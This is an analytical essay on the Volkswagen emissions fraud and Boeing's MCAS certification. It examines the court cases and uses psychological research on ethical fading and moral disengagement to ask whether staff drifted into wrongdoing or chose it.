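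The engineers then made the cheating more reliable. A car would now start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when the software detected a test. To improve detection, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Some employees again voiced concern and asked more senior supervisors for a decision, and in April 2013 the head of engine development approved the feature. Volkswagen installed it in new cars, and then in older ones when owners brought them in for maintenance. Staff told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

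Volkswagen's software checked the angle of the steering wheel, which, unlike engine temperature, does not indicate whether the engine needs protecting. In this software, the angle was useful only for distinguishing a test from road driving, so the engineers who built the check could hardly have mistaken its purpose.

### Answers for regulators

In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads and found that two, both Volkswagens, emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the limit allowed. Officials at the California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, asked the company why, and their questions grew more specific as the answers failed to satisfy them.

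Volkswagen's engineers formed a task force to draft the replies. Their supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and one of them emailed an employee that May to "please treat confidentially" what they were discussing. In October employees gave the Californians several false explanations, including the way people drove. For more than a year the company offered repairs that did not address the real cause. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting, at which an employee disobeyed them. Two weeks later another supervisor formally admitted that the defeat device existed, but gave the false impression that he had only just heard of it.

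Deleting documents took planning too. The company's American lawyers were about to order staff to keep everything relevant, and employees in Germany used the days before the order to delete files. After it took effect, at least two asked the outside engineering firm that had worked on the software to delete its copies. One supervisor had a colleague's assistant find a hard drive of supervisors' emails, and later asked his own assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen admits that employees deleted files to protect the company and themselves.

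These deletions came too late to provide much evidence about 2006. The July 2012 order to destroy the document is more revealing because nobody outside the company was asking questions yet, and the West Virginia results came 20 months later.

### What the courts have decided

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that Volkswagen pleaded guilty on 10 March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. American courts have sentenced only two of its employees. James Liang, an engineer who had worked in diesel development in Wolfsburg since 1983, admitted that he and others had planned the software once they realized that the engine could not satisfy both customers and the new standards. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison. That December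 the same judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt to seven years. Schmidt had run the Michigan office that dealt with American regulators and had helped to mislead them in 2015. Liang's cooperation with prosecutors helps to explain why his sentence was less than half as long as Schmidt's.

The German courts have tried more senior people. On 26 May 2025 the Braunschweig Regional Court convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial of nearly four years. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years, and the engineer Hanno Jelden two years and seven months. *Jail time for ex-VW managers over 'dieselgate' scandal* (Leggett, 2025) reported that Heinz-Jakob Neusser, a former executive, received a suspended sentence of a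 year and three months. A former head of department received a suspended sentence of a year and ten months. According to *Volkswagen Vz Aktie*, a page on the German stock-market site boerse.de, he was the first employee to admit the fraud to American authorities.

Prosecutors had asked for prison terms of two to four years, so the court gave Hadler a longer sentence than they had requested. Three of the four defendants had sought acquittal, according to the trade weekly Automobilwoche. All four regard themselves as scapegoats and have appealed. Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reported on 24 November 2026 that the judgment was not yet final.

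A fifth fraud trial opened in Braunschweig that day, with six defendants and hearings planned until December 2028, so the court is now running four trials at once. Prosecutors accuse the six, among other things, of knowing about the software and failing to stop the cars from being made and sold. Two of the defence lawyers have rejected the charges. In the fourth trial, prosecutors dropped the cases against eight of the original eleven defendants in return for payments, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*. The court has provisionally halted the trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, because of his health. He denies any criminal responsibility.

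The only final German criminal judgment dates from 2023, when a Munich court gave Rupert Stadler, formerly Audi's chief executive, a suspended sentence of a year and nine months. He also had to pay €1.1 million, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The court held that he must have known of possible manipulation by July 2016 at the latest and had let sales continue until early 2018, according to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*. The scandal was already public by July 2016. A second Munich trial, of two former members of Audi's board and two engineers, began in February 2026. In October 2026 an appeals court in Celle threw out the shareholders' approval of a settlement under which Stadler would have paid Volkswagen €4.1 million, as *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* reports.

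Fraud in German law requires intent, so the Braunschweig judges must have found that the four men knew about the deception. But a man can knowingly deceive a regulator without feeling that it is very wrong, and a court doesn't have to decide whether he felt that way. The testimony is also open to dispute, because German authorities have opened more than 30 cases against people suspected of giving false evidence at the Braunschweig trials.

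### The case for drift

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, argued for drift in *The New Yorker* in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke. He doubted that anyone had planned a fraud. Engineers adjust engine software all the time, and he suggested that many small adjustments, each of which seemed reasonable to the people making it, had added up to a defeat device. He took the idea from Vaughan. A few months later, Jerry Useem also used her work in an *Atlantic* article that compared Volkswagen with *Challenger* and the Ford Pinto.

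Both men were writing more than a year before Volkswagen admitted the facts, so they had to guess at what had happened inside the company. Their guess was sensible, because outsiders usually imagine a villain and often there isn't one. Parts of the later record fit it quite well. The software already existed at Audi and had an innocuous name. In 2012 the engineers handled its failure like any other fault, by finding the cause and improving the part.

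The change in what people objected to may be the best evidence for drift. In 2006 engineers objected to the software itself. In the dispute that ended in April 2013, the objection was specifically to adding the steering-wheel check, and the company's admissions don't mention anyone proposing to remove the existing software. This looks like Vaughan's moving baseline, though it is unclear whether the engineers had stopped minding the original software or had given up arguing about it.

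The order of events is evidence against drift. In the O-ring case the engineers first grew comfortable with the damage, and alarm spread among them only in 1985, but at Volkswagen the warning came first. The May 2006 email stated the function's purpose and ruled out using it. Within months, objections reached the head of department, who settled the matter with an order. Thiokol's engineers also showed NASA, their customer, charts of the erosion. Volkswagen's staff described their emission controls to American officials in detail but left out this function. They had to mislead the officials again for each new model year from 2009 on to get the cars certified.

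A defender of drift has a good reply to the point about concealment. People can hide something from the authorities while regarding it as normal among themselves. Most drivers who slow down for a speed camera know they were breaking the limit, and many feel no guilt because everybody they know drives that way. So the secrecy shows that Volkswagen's staff knew the rule, and perhaps only that. But this reply also makes the fraud look less like drift. The threat of punishment would have done little to stop Vaughan's engineers, who believed that the boosters were safe, whereas drivers who slow down for cameras are responding to that threat. If Volkswagen's engineers were like those drivers, better detection might have deterred them, and the explanation is closer to calculation than to drift.

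The reply also doesn't account for the engineers who objected. Under the drivers' model, colleagues should find the cheating unremarkable, but some of Volkswagen's engineers questioned it in 2006 and again in 2012, when the steering-wheel check came up.

### Mistake, misconduct and calculation

Kedrosky's argument blurs the distinction Vaughan drew between mistake and misconduct in *The Dark Side of Organizations* (1999). She defined misconduct as people breaking laws, regulations or internal rules in their jobs to pursue the organization's goals. A mistake can kill just as many people, but those who make it are working within the rules as they understand them. That is why it mattered so much to her that the three NASA decisions she checked had complied with the rules. By her definition, Volkswagen's conduct was misconduct from the day the engineers began building the software into cars for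 sale in America.

She had studied misconduct before, in a 1983 book on the American drugstore chain Revco, which had sent Ohio's Medicaid programme false claims for prescriptions. Officials had rejected a large number of Revco's claims, and the executives behind the scheme knew they were submitting false ones but saw this as a way of collecting money that the state owed them. They seem closer to the people at Volkswagen than the booster engineers do.

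Vaughan's case against amoral calculation at NASA does not transfer to Volkswagen. She argued that managers approved the Challenger launch because they believed, from the analysis they had, that the joint would hold. The usual account was that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives under pressure to keep to the schedule. The stakes support Vaughan, because a failed booster would destroy the shuttle on live television and harm NASA far more than any delay. Even managers who cared only about NASA's interests would have waited if they had expected a failure.

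At Volkswagen, by contrast, a calculation of the company's interest could have favored cheating. The nitrogen oxides from any one car are invisible, the people they harm will never trace the harm to it, and the software could recognize the test that regulators relied on. Someone who weighed only the company's interest could reasonably have expected the cheat to stay hidden for years, as it did. In the third Braunschweig trial, prosecutors allege, but have not proved, that the defendants made a deliberate calculation, seeking the largest possible profits for the company to increase their own salaries and bonuses.

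### A decision first, habit later

Nothing in the record of 2006 and 2007 suggests that the supervisors drifted into the fraud. They knew that the engine could not pass emissions tests honestly, and they heard objections twice. They also told people not to get caught, which makes sense only if they knew they had something to hide. Drift may well explain how Audi first came to have the function, but little of the evidence about Audi's early years is public.

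The years after 2008 are harder to judge, because the company now had staff who had inherited the software and might be expected to treat cheating as routine. The supervisor who approved the steering-wheel check had joined Volkswagen only in October 2011, nine months before engineers explained the device to him. He responded by ordering them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. He was too new for long exposure to small departures from the rules to explain that order. The engineers below him had longer experience with the software, and they may have asked him to decide because they had honest doubts or because they wanted a superior's name on the decision.

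Incremental commitment probably explains the long middle of the story better than normalization does. Under the Clean Air Act, the maximum civil fine in those years was $37,500 a car. For 100,000 cars that came to

100,000 × $37,500 = $3.75 billion,

and the figure rose with each car sold. In 2006 an honest engineer's advice would have cost the company a delayed or cancelled product. By 2013 the same advice meant confessing to several years of illegal sales. Nobody had to stop seeing the wrong for it to become harder to end each year.

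Any judgment is weakest on how the ordinary developers saw what they were doing. By January 2017 Volkswagen had dismissed six people over the affair, suspended eight and disciplined three, in total fewer than half the number who had deleted files. The courts have concentrated on managers. The Statement of Facts also contains little about the years from 2008 to 2011, when the software was working, no regulator was asking about it, and a programmer might have maintained it for months without anyone mentioning what it was for.

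## Losing sight of the ethical question, and justifying the answer

A programmer who maintained Volkswagen's software in 2009 might have stopped thinking about what it was for, or might have known what it was for and had a reason to think it was all right. Psychologists call the first ethical fading, in which the person does not see a wrong, and the second moral disengagement, in which the person sees the wrong and excuses it.

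### How the question drops out of view

Tenbrunsel and Messick introduced the idea of fading in *Ethical Fading* (2004). They argued that people deceive themselves into believing they have kept to their principles while acting in their own interest, and that the ethical side of the decision recedes into the background. Tenbrunsel and Messick called this an "internal con game" and named four things that make it easier.

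Euphemism is the most familiar way of losing sight of the ethical question. *Ethical Fading*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, gives the example of people who say they didn't bribe anyone and just "greased the wheels". According to the Prindle Institute's *The Dangers of Ethical Fading in the Workplace*, Army officers with more duties than they could fulfil told researchers that they got by with "fudging" and "checking the box", meaning that they had submitted false reports.

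People can also lose sight of the ethical question through a slippery slope, in which they compare each decision with the one before it instead of with the original standard. The coin-jar experiment, in which the estimates were gradually inflated, was an attempt to test this.

People also misjudge what caused a harm, and so whether they had any part in it. An engineer who says nothing while a colleague files a misleading report may blame the whole deception on the colleague, even though one objection would have stopped it.

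Finally, people see a situation mostly from their own side. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, cite research on dividing scarce resources in which most people took more than others thought they deserved and did not realize it.

Rees and colleagues argue that ethical fading depends on how a person frames a decision when making it. Engineers who think of a test report only as a scheduling problem will weigh the schedule and not consider honesty, however much they value it. Before and after a decision, people think about how they ought to behave, which helps explain why they predict and remember their own conduct too favorably. While making the decision, they think about what is practical.

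The main example in that paper is less convincing. Readers choose among four investment funds, and most people pick the one with high, steady returns, which match those of a fund that fed money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. But people who pick it have failed to detect a fraud, which is a mistake about the facts. Rees and colleagues also quote a trader who noticed the problem and then avoided thinking about it. He said that he and his colleagues knew Madoff's gains were statistically impossible and wondered how he did it, but "You'd stop yourself from wondering."

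People can avoid an ethical question without losing sight of it. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, distinguishes between controlling what one pays attention to, redefining what one has done, and misremembering it later. She illustrates the first with Hewlett-Packard, whose private detectives impersonated board members in the mid-2000s to get their phone records. Senior officials kept asking the legal department whether this was lawful until they heard that it was not technically illegal.

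### A small fine that increased cheating

*Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports the best-known evidence for ethical fading, and it appeared five years before the theory. In its experiments, participants played manufacturers in an industry that emitted toxic gas. To head off legislation, the industry had voluntarily agreed to run expensive equipment that limited the emissions. Some participants faced a modest fine for breaking the agreement, and others faced none. Those who faced a fine cheated more, although it should have made cheating less attractive, as Bazerman and Tenbrunsel recount in an article on the website Almendron.

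Tenbrunsel and Messick ran three studies and explained the result in two steps. First, a penalty affects what kind of decision people think they are making. Participants tended to see an ethical choice when there was no fine and a business choice when there was one. Second, the kind of decision determines whether people consider the size of the penalty at all. Suppose the equipment costs $100,000 to run and the fine, allowing for the chance of escaping detection, averages $10,000. Someone who treats the choice as business will cheat and save $90,000, whereas someone who treats it as a question of keeping a promise may never do the calculation. By this logic, a small fine leads to more cheating than no fine, but a large enough one would make the cheats comply.

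*Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* offers a different explanation, that punishing selfish behaviour undermines people's trust in one another's motives. A manufacturer who learns of the fine may conclude that the others are keeping the agreement only because of it, expect them to cheat, and cheat first. Both explanations can be true, but only Tenbrunsel and Messick's involves ethical fading. The experiment was a role-play with no real gas emissions, and its fine was modest compared with the prison sentence that a fraudulent engineer risks.

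The result makes it harder to tell fading from amoral calculation. According to a passage that City Ethics quotes, participants who faced a compliance system seemed to ask themselves how likely they were to get caught and what the penalty would be, which is what an amoral calculator would ask. When Volkswagen staff worked out the possible fines per vehicle in 2014, they may have known all along that the cheating was wrong, or they may have come to see it as a business risk.

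The Ford Pinto case raises the same difficulty. The Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *Ethical Fading* recounts that Ford left the fuel tank unchanged after an analysis suggested that paying off lawsuits would be cheaper than an $11 repair to each car, and Tenbrunsel attributes this to fading. If that is what happened, the analysis is at least as good evidence of deliberate calculation as of fading. The two explanations differ only in what the managers would have thought if somebody had plainly asked them the ethical question.

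### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura set out the theory of moral disengagement in 1986. People usually refrain from acts they consider wrong because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards. Moral disengagement lets them commit such acts without much distress and without giving up their standards. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) describes Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. The engineering examples that follow illustrate these mechanisms but do not prove that anybody relied on them.

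Three of the mechanisms make the act itself look better. Moral justification presents it as serving a greater good. A Theranos technician might have justified releasing a doubtful result by reasoning that cheap blood tests would eventually save lives. Euphemistic labelling gives the act a harmless name, as when Volkswagen's engineers called a defeat device the "acoustic function". Advantageous comparison compares it with something worse. An engineer whose engine slightly exceeds the emissions limit can point to a competitor that exceeds it by far more.

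Two more mechanisms make the person seem less responsible. In displacement of responsibility, people attribute what they did to someone in authority. When Brian Russell of Thiokol explained why he had tried to close the O-ring problem, he said he was asked to. That may have been true, but it is also the usual form of this excuse. In diffusion of responsibility, people spread it over a group. Moore and colleagues cite Vaughan's account of the lead-up to the *Challenger* launch as an example. Engineers can do the same in any review where a dozen of them each approve one page of a report.

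The remaining three concern the people who get hurt. Distortion of consequences means minimizing the harm, as when a diesel engineer reasons that the exhaust from one car has never made anybody ill. Dehumanization means treating victims as undeserving of ordinary consideration. Its full form is more typical of war than of engineering, but a technician who handles only barcoded tubes can come close to forgetting the patients. Attribution of blame means holding the victims responsible for the harm. In 2014, Volkswagen's staff told Californian officials that the high emissions might come from the way people drove. They were lying to a regulator, but blaming drivers would also have given them a private excuse.

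People often combine several justifications. Moore, the 2012 paper's first author, had a business student who wrote that he would never steal and, in the next paragraph, that he took a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. The student called this "a new Starbucks purchasing policy", said the cost to the company was "minute and irrelevant", and presented it as resistance to a greedy corporation. When Moore pointed out the contradiction, he repeated that it was not theft because he wouldn't steal, and she detected no insincerity.

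Euphemism is both one of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement and one of the four aids to ethical fading, but it works differently in each. In fading, a mild name keeps the ethical question from arising, while in disengagement it softens something the person already recognizes as wrong. Volkswagen's term "acoustic function" could have worked either way. The engineer who warned colleagues about the function in 2006 saw the problem despite the name, but the name may have kept a programmer who inherited the code in 2010 from seeing much of it.

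### Measuring a readiness to make excuses

Moore and colleagues wanted to know whether some people excuse themselves more readily than others, and whether those people behave worse. They tried 74 statements on 454 working adults and kept the 47 that worked best. After testing 194 more people, they built scales of 24, 16 and 8 items from these. The three scales ranked people almost identically, so they chose the shortest, which has one item for each mechanism. *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance* used an eight-item scale of this kind and gives two example items. One says that people should not be held accountable if they only did what an authority figure told them to do. The other says that it is excusable to do things that are "technically wrong" if all one's friends do them.

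Scores on the scale predicted misconduct moderately well. American undergraduates with higher scores admitted more cheating, lying and stealing a month later. The correlation was 0.31, which means the scores accounted for about a tenth of the differences between students. Some of this overlapped with other personality measures, covering traits such as empathy and ruthlessness, which accounted for 8 percent of the differences without the new scale and 11 percent with it.

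A test with 304 business students came closer to the position of an engineer under orders. They read about a junior trader whose supervisor wants a client to receive a fax containing fraudulent information, and wrote down what they would do. Eighteen percent said they would send it. Each extra point on the scale, which ran from one to seven, multiplied the odds of sending it by 2.15. Moore and colleagues translate this as "115% more likely", which overstates it, because odds are not probabilities. For a student with an 18 percent chance of sending the fax, the odds are 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22. Then

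0.22 × 2.15 ≈ 0.47, and 0.47 / 1.47 ≈ 0.32,

so one more point raises the chance to about 32 percent. That is still a large difference, and the scale was the only measure in the study that predicted the choice. The confidence interval on the 2.15 is wide, from 1.35 to 3.43. In a later study of 141 employees, the scale also predicted unethical conduct that supervisors and co-workers reported, which is harder evidence than people's accounts of themselves.

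Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later pooled many such studies in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*. They found that people who disengaged more also committed more misconduct at work, helped colleagues less and did their jobs worse. Abusive supervisors and office politics were strongly associated with disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment protected against it only weakly. The results did not differ significantly between studies that measured disengagement as a lasting trait and those that measured it as a state of mind in a particular situation. Euphemism was more strongly linked to misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility were, although Ogunfowora and colleagues call this finding preliminary because few studies had separated the mechanisms.

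A personality scale can help predict which of 300 students would send the fax, but it is not well suited to explaining why ordinary staff go along. About 40 Volkswagen employees deleted files, and the company is unlikely to have hired 40 people who happened to be unusually good at making excuses. Fida and colleagues (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, object that much of the research has looked for "bad apples", and they propose studying disengagement as something organizations do collectively.

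Many of these studies also count misconduct that harms the employer or colleagues, such as stealing, whereas Volkswagen's engineers cheated on their employer's behalf. *A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour*, a recent analysis of 410 studies with 140,808 participants, covers misconduct meant to help the employer. Employees under stress from their organization engaged in it partly through moral disengagement. Employees who felt drawn to their organization did so partly because they identified with it. Excuses therefore explain only some of this misconduct, and perhaps little of it among the most loyal staff.

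### Before the act or after it

In Bandura's theory, the excuse comes first and makes the act possible. The pooled data fit this, since disengagement was linked to misconduct partly through weaker awareness of the moral issue, more lenient judgment and less expectation of guilt. But people who have already done wrong also have a motive to find an excuse, so a correlation between excuses and misconduct doesn't show which came first.

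Experiments have found that people justify wrongdoing both before and after they do it. Moore describes one by Shalvi and colleagues (2011) in which participants rolled a die and received, in dollars, the number they reported. Those who rolled several times but had to report the first roll lied more than those who rolled only once, particularly when a later roll was high. They could use the high roll to justify the lie before telling it. Mills (1958) asked schoolchildren for their views on cheating and then gave them a chance to cheat. The children who cheated became more lenient about it afterwards, especially those who had done it for a small prize.

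Over months or years, misconduct probably makes excuses come more easily, and the excuses make further misconduct easier. *Withstanding moral disengagement*, which drew on samples of 359 and 1,308 people, treats moral disengagement as a link in the process by which misconduct at work becomes routine. If the Volkswagen staff who objected to the software in 2006 were the same people who were improving it in 2012, this would help explain the change.

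These excuses may help people do wrong without sparing them guilt afterwards. Bandura's account implies that people who use them should feel little guilt, and Kacmar, Carlson and colleagues (2019), in *But I Still Feel Guilt*, found this among 226 employees for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as mistreating colleagues. But in three studies in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*, people prone to disengagement reported more guilt after misconduct, and the 2022 meta-analysis also found more guilt and shame. Yan, Okimoto and Solnet (2024), in *Recovery and Recidivism*, found that employees who did wrong for their organization thought less well of themselves morally.

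### What could tell them apart

Not seeing a wrong and excusing it are different by definition, but they are harder to separate in a person's mind. Ethics Unwrapped describes disengagement as easing the discomfort people feel when an ethical issue has not faded. But *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees' Behavior* says disengagement can also work automatically and in advance, so that people never perceive a conflict with their standards. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, since it found that disengagement reduced awareness of the moral issue. Someone who uses an excuse often enough may eventually stop seeing the ethical issue, as in ethical fading.

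An experimenter could ask participants a plain question that might remind them of a standard they had lost sight of, and see who already had a justification ready. Taking an excuse away, for example by telling staff that a supervisor's approval does not protect them, should change the behaviour of people who were relying on it. But the announcement would also remind everyone else of the ethical question, so this test could not fully separate the two groups. Rees and colleagues cite work by Kern and Chugh (2009) in which negotiators facing a loss lied more than those facing a gain, but only when they were in a hurry. This suggests that their lying was not a considered choice, because a considered reason to lie should also have applied when they had more time.

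Interviews after a scandal cannot distinguish people who never saw the wrong from people who excused it, even when the witnesses are honest. Both groups will tend to remember having acted decently, and both may sincerely say that it did not seem like an ethical matter. By then, the act may also have changed the standard by which the person judges it, as Mills's schoolchildren show. Asking whether something felt wrong also raises a question the person may not have considered at the time. Denny Gioia's memory of the Pinto decisions is consistent with ethical fading, but years of forgetting could also explain it.

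The remaining evidence is what people wrote at the time. Volkswagen's developers argued in 2006 about whether to use the software at all, so nobody in that dispute can simply have lost sight of the issue. Those who went on to build the device must have found an excuse, made a calculation or been afraid to refuse.

The chat between the two Boeing pilots in November 2016 is closer to a textbook case of an ethical question and an excuse coming up together. One pilot raised the question of honesty himself, and his colleague immediately gave a reason why it did not apply, which was that no one had told them. If true, that was a fair answer about the past, but it did not justify staying silent from then on.

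## How technical language hid the risk of Boeing's MCAS

For about six years, Boeing's staff described MCAS in mostly accurate words that made it sound smaller than it was. It is less clear whom the words misled, since some of the people who used them knew better and others seem to have believed them.

### What a milder word does to judgment

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested how people's judgment of an action changes when a harsh term is replaced with a related, pleasanter one, such as "torture" with "enhanced interrogation". Across experiments with 1,906 people living in the United States, participants judged an action more favourably when they read the pleasanter term. The effect was smaller when the description gave more detail about what had happened, but it didn't disappear. Participants also regarded both versions as largely truthful, so a speaker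 can sway people with a pleasanter term without seeming to lie.

Boeing's case differs from the experiment in some ways. In PsyPost's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, Walker pointed out that participants knew nothing of the speaker's biases or self-interest. The FAA, however, knew what Boeing stood to gain. Boeing's engineers also had all the detail, which should have weakened the effect on them. Their words worked more as classifications than as euphemisms like "enhanced interrogation", since calling a system old, minor or rare helps determine how closely anyone will examine it.

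### A correction for a rare manoeuvre

In 2011 Boeing needed a quick answer to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. Because they didn't fit under the low wings, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle. In a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, pilots felt the control column slacken where the FAA requires a smooth force. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but found them unsatisfactory and chose MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the small wing at the tail (the horizontal stabilizer).

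Most of what the public knows about this history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and its Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report quotes Boeing's emails at length, so readers can judge them without accepting the Democrats' conclusions.

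The original MCAS could act only at high speed, in conditions airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing had already given the same name to a system on an Air Force tanker, but the two systems posed very different risks. The tanker's version moved the stabilizer once per activation, used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column. The 737's version could act repeatedly and relied on one sensor at a time, and pilots had to follow a separate procedure to stop it.

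### An "addition to Speed Trim"

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, listed MCAS among the things that might prevent this. Later that month, staff recorded the problem in a company database. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", they wrote, because it meant changing manuals and training. They suggested dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as a revision of Speed Trim, a function on earlier 737s that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

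According to the minutes of 7 June, emphasizing that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Staff would therefore keep the name MCAS inside Boeing but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. When consulted, an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan.

The label cannot have misled the people at that meeting, because they chose it, wrote down why and kept a different name for their own use. Using one name with colleagues and another with regulators fits amoral calculation. But the minutes mention only the costs of paperwork and training, and contain no sign that anyone thought the software dangerous. The staff also recorded the plan in a compliance database and showed it to the person who represented the FAA, which people seldom do with a plan they are ashamed of. By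 contrast, Volkswagen's head of engine development told his staff not to get caught. The Boeing minutes fit ethical fading at least as well as amoral calculation, since staff may have seen a question about candour as one about the cost of manuals.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification of Speed Trim that would rarely activate. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the certification, concluded that FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper on MCAS if they had been fully informed. It also thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

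The label may also have influenced Boeing's decision to drop a warning light for MCAS, which a November 2012 design memo had included. Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company dropped it because the Speed Trim failure light would do the same job. Notes from a May 2014 meeting list an MCAS failure as minor if a light announced it and major if none did, and describe Speed Trim as "not all that reliable". The MCAS light would have come on only when MCAS failed to act, so it would not have warned the Lion Air crew that the software was acting wrongly, but it would have shown pilots that MCAS existed. Indonesian investigators concluded that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its stabilizer movements for those of Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

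### "Typical" and "slow" pilots

Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted by mistake, pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for, and stop it within about four seconds. On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues the results of simulator tests. One test pilot, with "teamwork", had reacted in about four seconds, but another had taken more than ten and found the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

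The engineer asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would respond quickly enough for Boeing to rate the failure as "hazardous", the less severe category, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some would not. The rating mattered because, under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe. Boeing's final rating was not severe enough to require a second sensor.

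From July 2015 to June 2018, Boeing repeated the simulator result in six versions of an internal engineering document. The document gave a "typical" reaction time of about four seconds and said that a "slow reaction time scenario" of more than 10 seconds had been catastrophic. Going by the 2012 email, each description was based on a single pilot, so the wording made one bad result out of two look like a rare exception. The wording barely changed after March 2016, when Boeing made MCAS much more powerful.

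The word "typical" probably didn't fool the people who wrote the document, since they put the catastrophic result in the next sentence. They are also unlikely to have been trying to hide that result, since it was copied six times. But the wording made the result easier for a busy reader to miss. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received versions of the document, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, said they had not known of the result either.

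The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, and the international panel could find no studies to support it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope when a failed sensor set off MCAS and several alarms at once, as happened on both flights.

### A stronger system, described in the old words

By early 2016 test pilots had found that the MAX also handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. Engineers proposed letting MCAS act there and raising its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Since

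2.5 / 0.6 ≈ 4.2,

each activation could now move the stabilizer about four times as far. The programme's leaders approved the change on 30 March, at a meeting whose slides had the title "Stall Characteristics – Mitigation". A manager recorded it afterwards as "an update to the MCAS control law" for "a special case".

This language may well have misled Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change. He told the committee's staff that when he signed off on MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. No engineers reported to him directly, so he depended on summaries. Still, he could have asked what would happen if a sensor failed.

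That same morning Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed the FAA group that set training rules and asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". Engineers call a system transparent when its users don't notice it, which is nearly the opposite of the word's other sense, open about what is going on. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

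The House Committee found no evidence that Forkner knew about it either. Teal and Leverkuhn both said someone should have told him, but weren't sure anyone had. He had been open about the software's function in July 2014, when he and a colleague showed Southwest Airlines slides explaining that MCAS moved the nose down on its own, outside normal flight. His email probably repeated an outdated description that he still believed, in which case the description misled him as well as the FAA.

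Forkner knew about the redesign by 15 November 2016, when he wrote in the chat with his colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Ignorance therefore can't explain why he emailed the FAA again on 17 January 2017, asking it to remove MCAS from the tables that listed the differences between the old and new aircraft for pilots. He may have thought, as Boeing's engineers did, that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because they already knew how to stop a runaway stabilizer.

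Mark Forkner's acquittal in 2022 means prosecutors did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't settle what he believed in January 2017. Boeing's admission doesn't settle it either, because the company made it on its own behalf, to avoid a trial.

### "I don't think it is safety"

In June 2016 a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. One engineer, an authorized representative, thought this "ratchiness" deserved a formal problem report. Six months earlier, the same engineer had asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Another colleague asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading and was told, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

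An engineer then asked whether the test pilot's problem was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague answered, "I don't think it is safety", except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position. Both aircraft crashed this way. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. Investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

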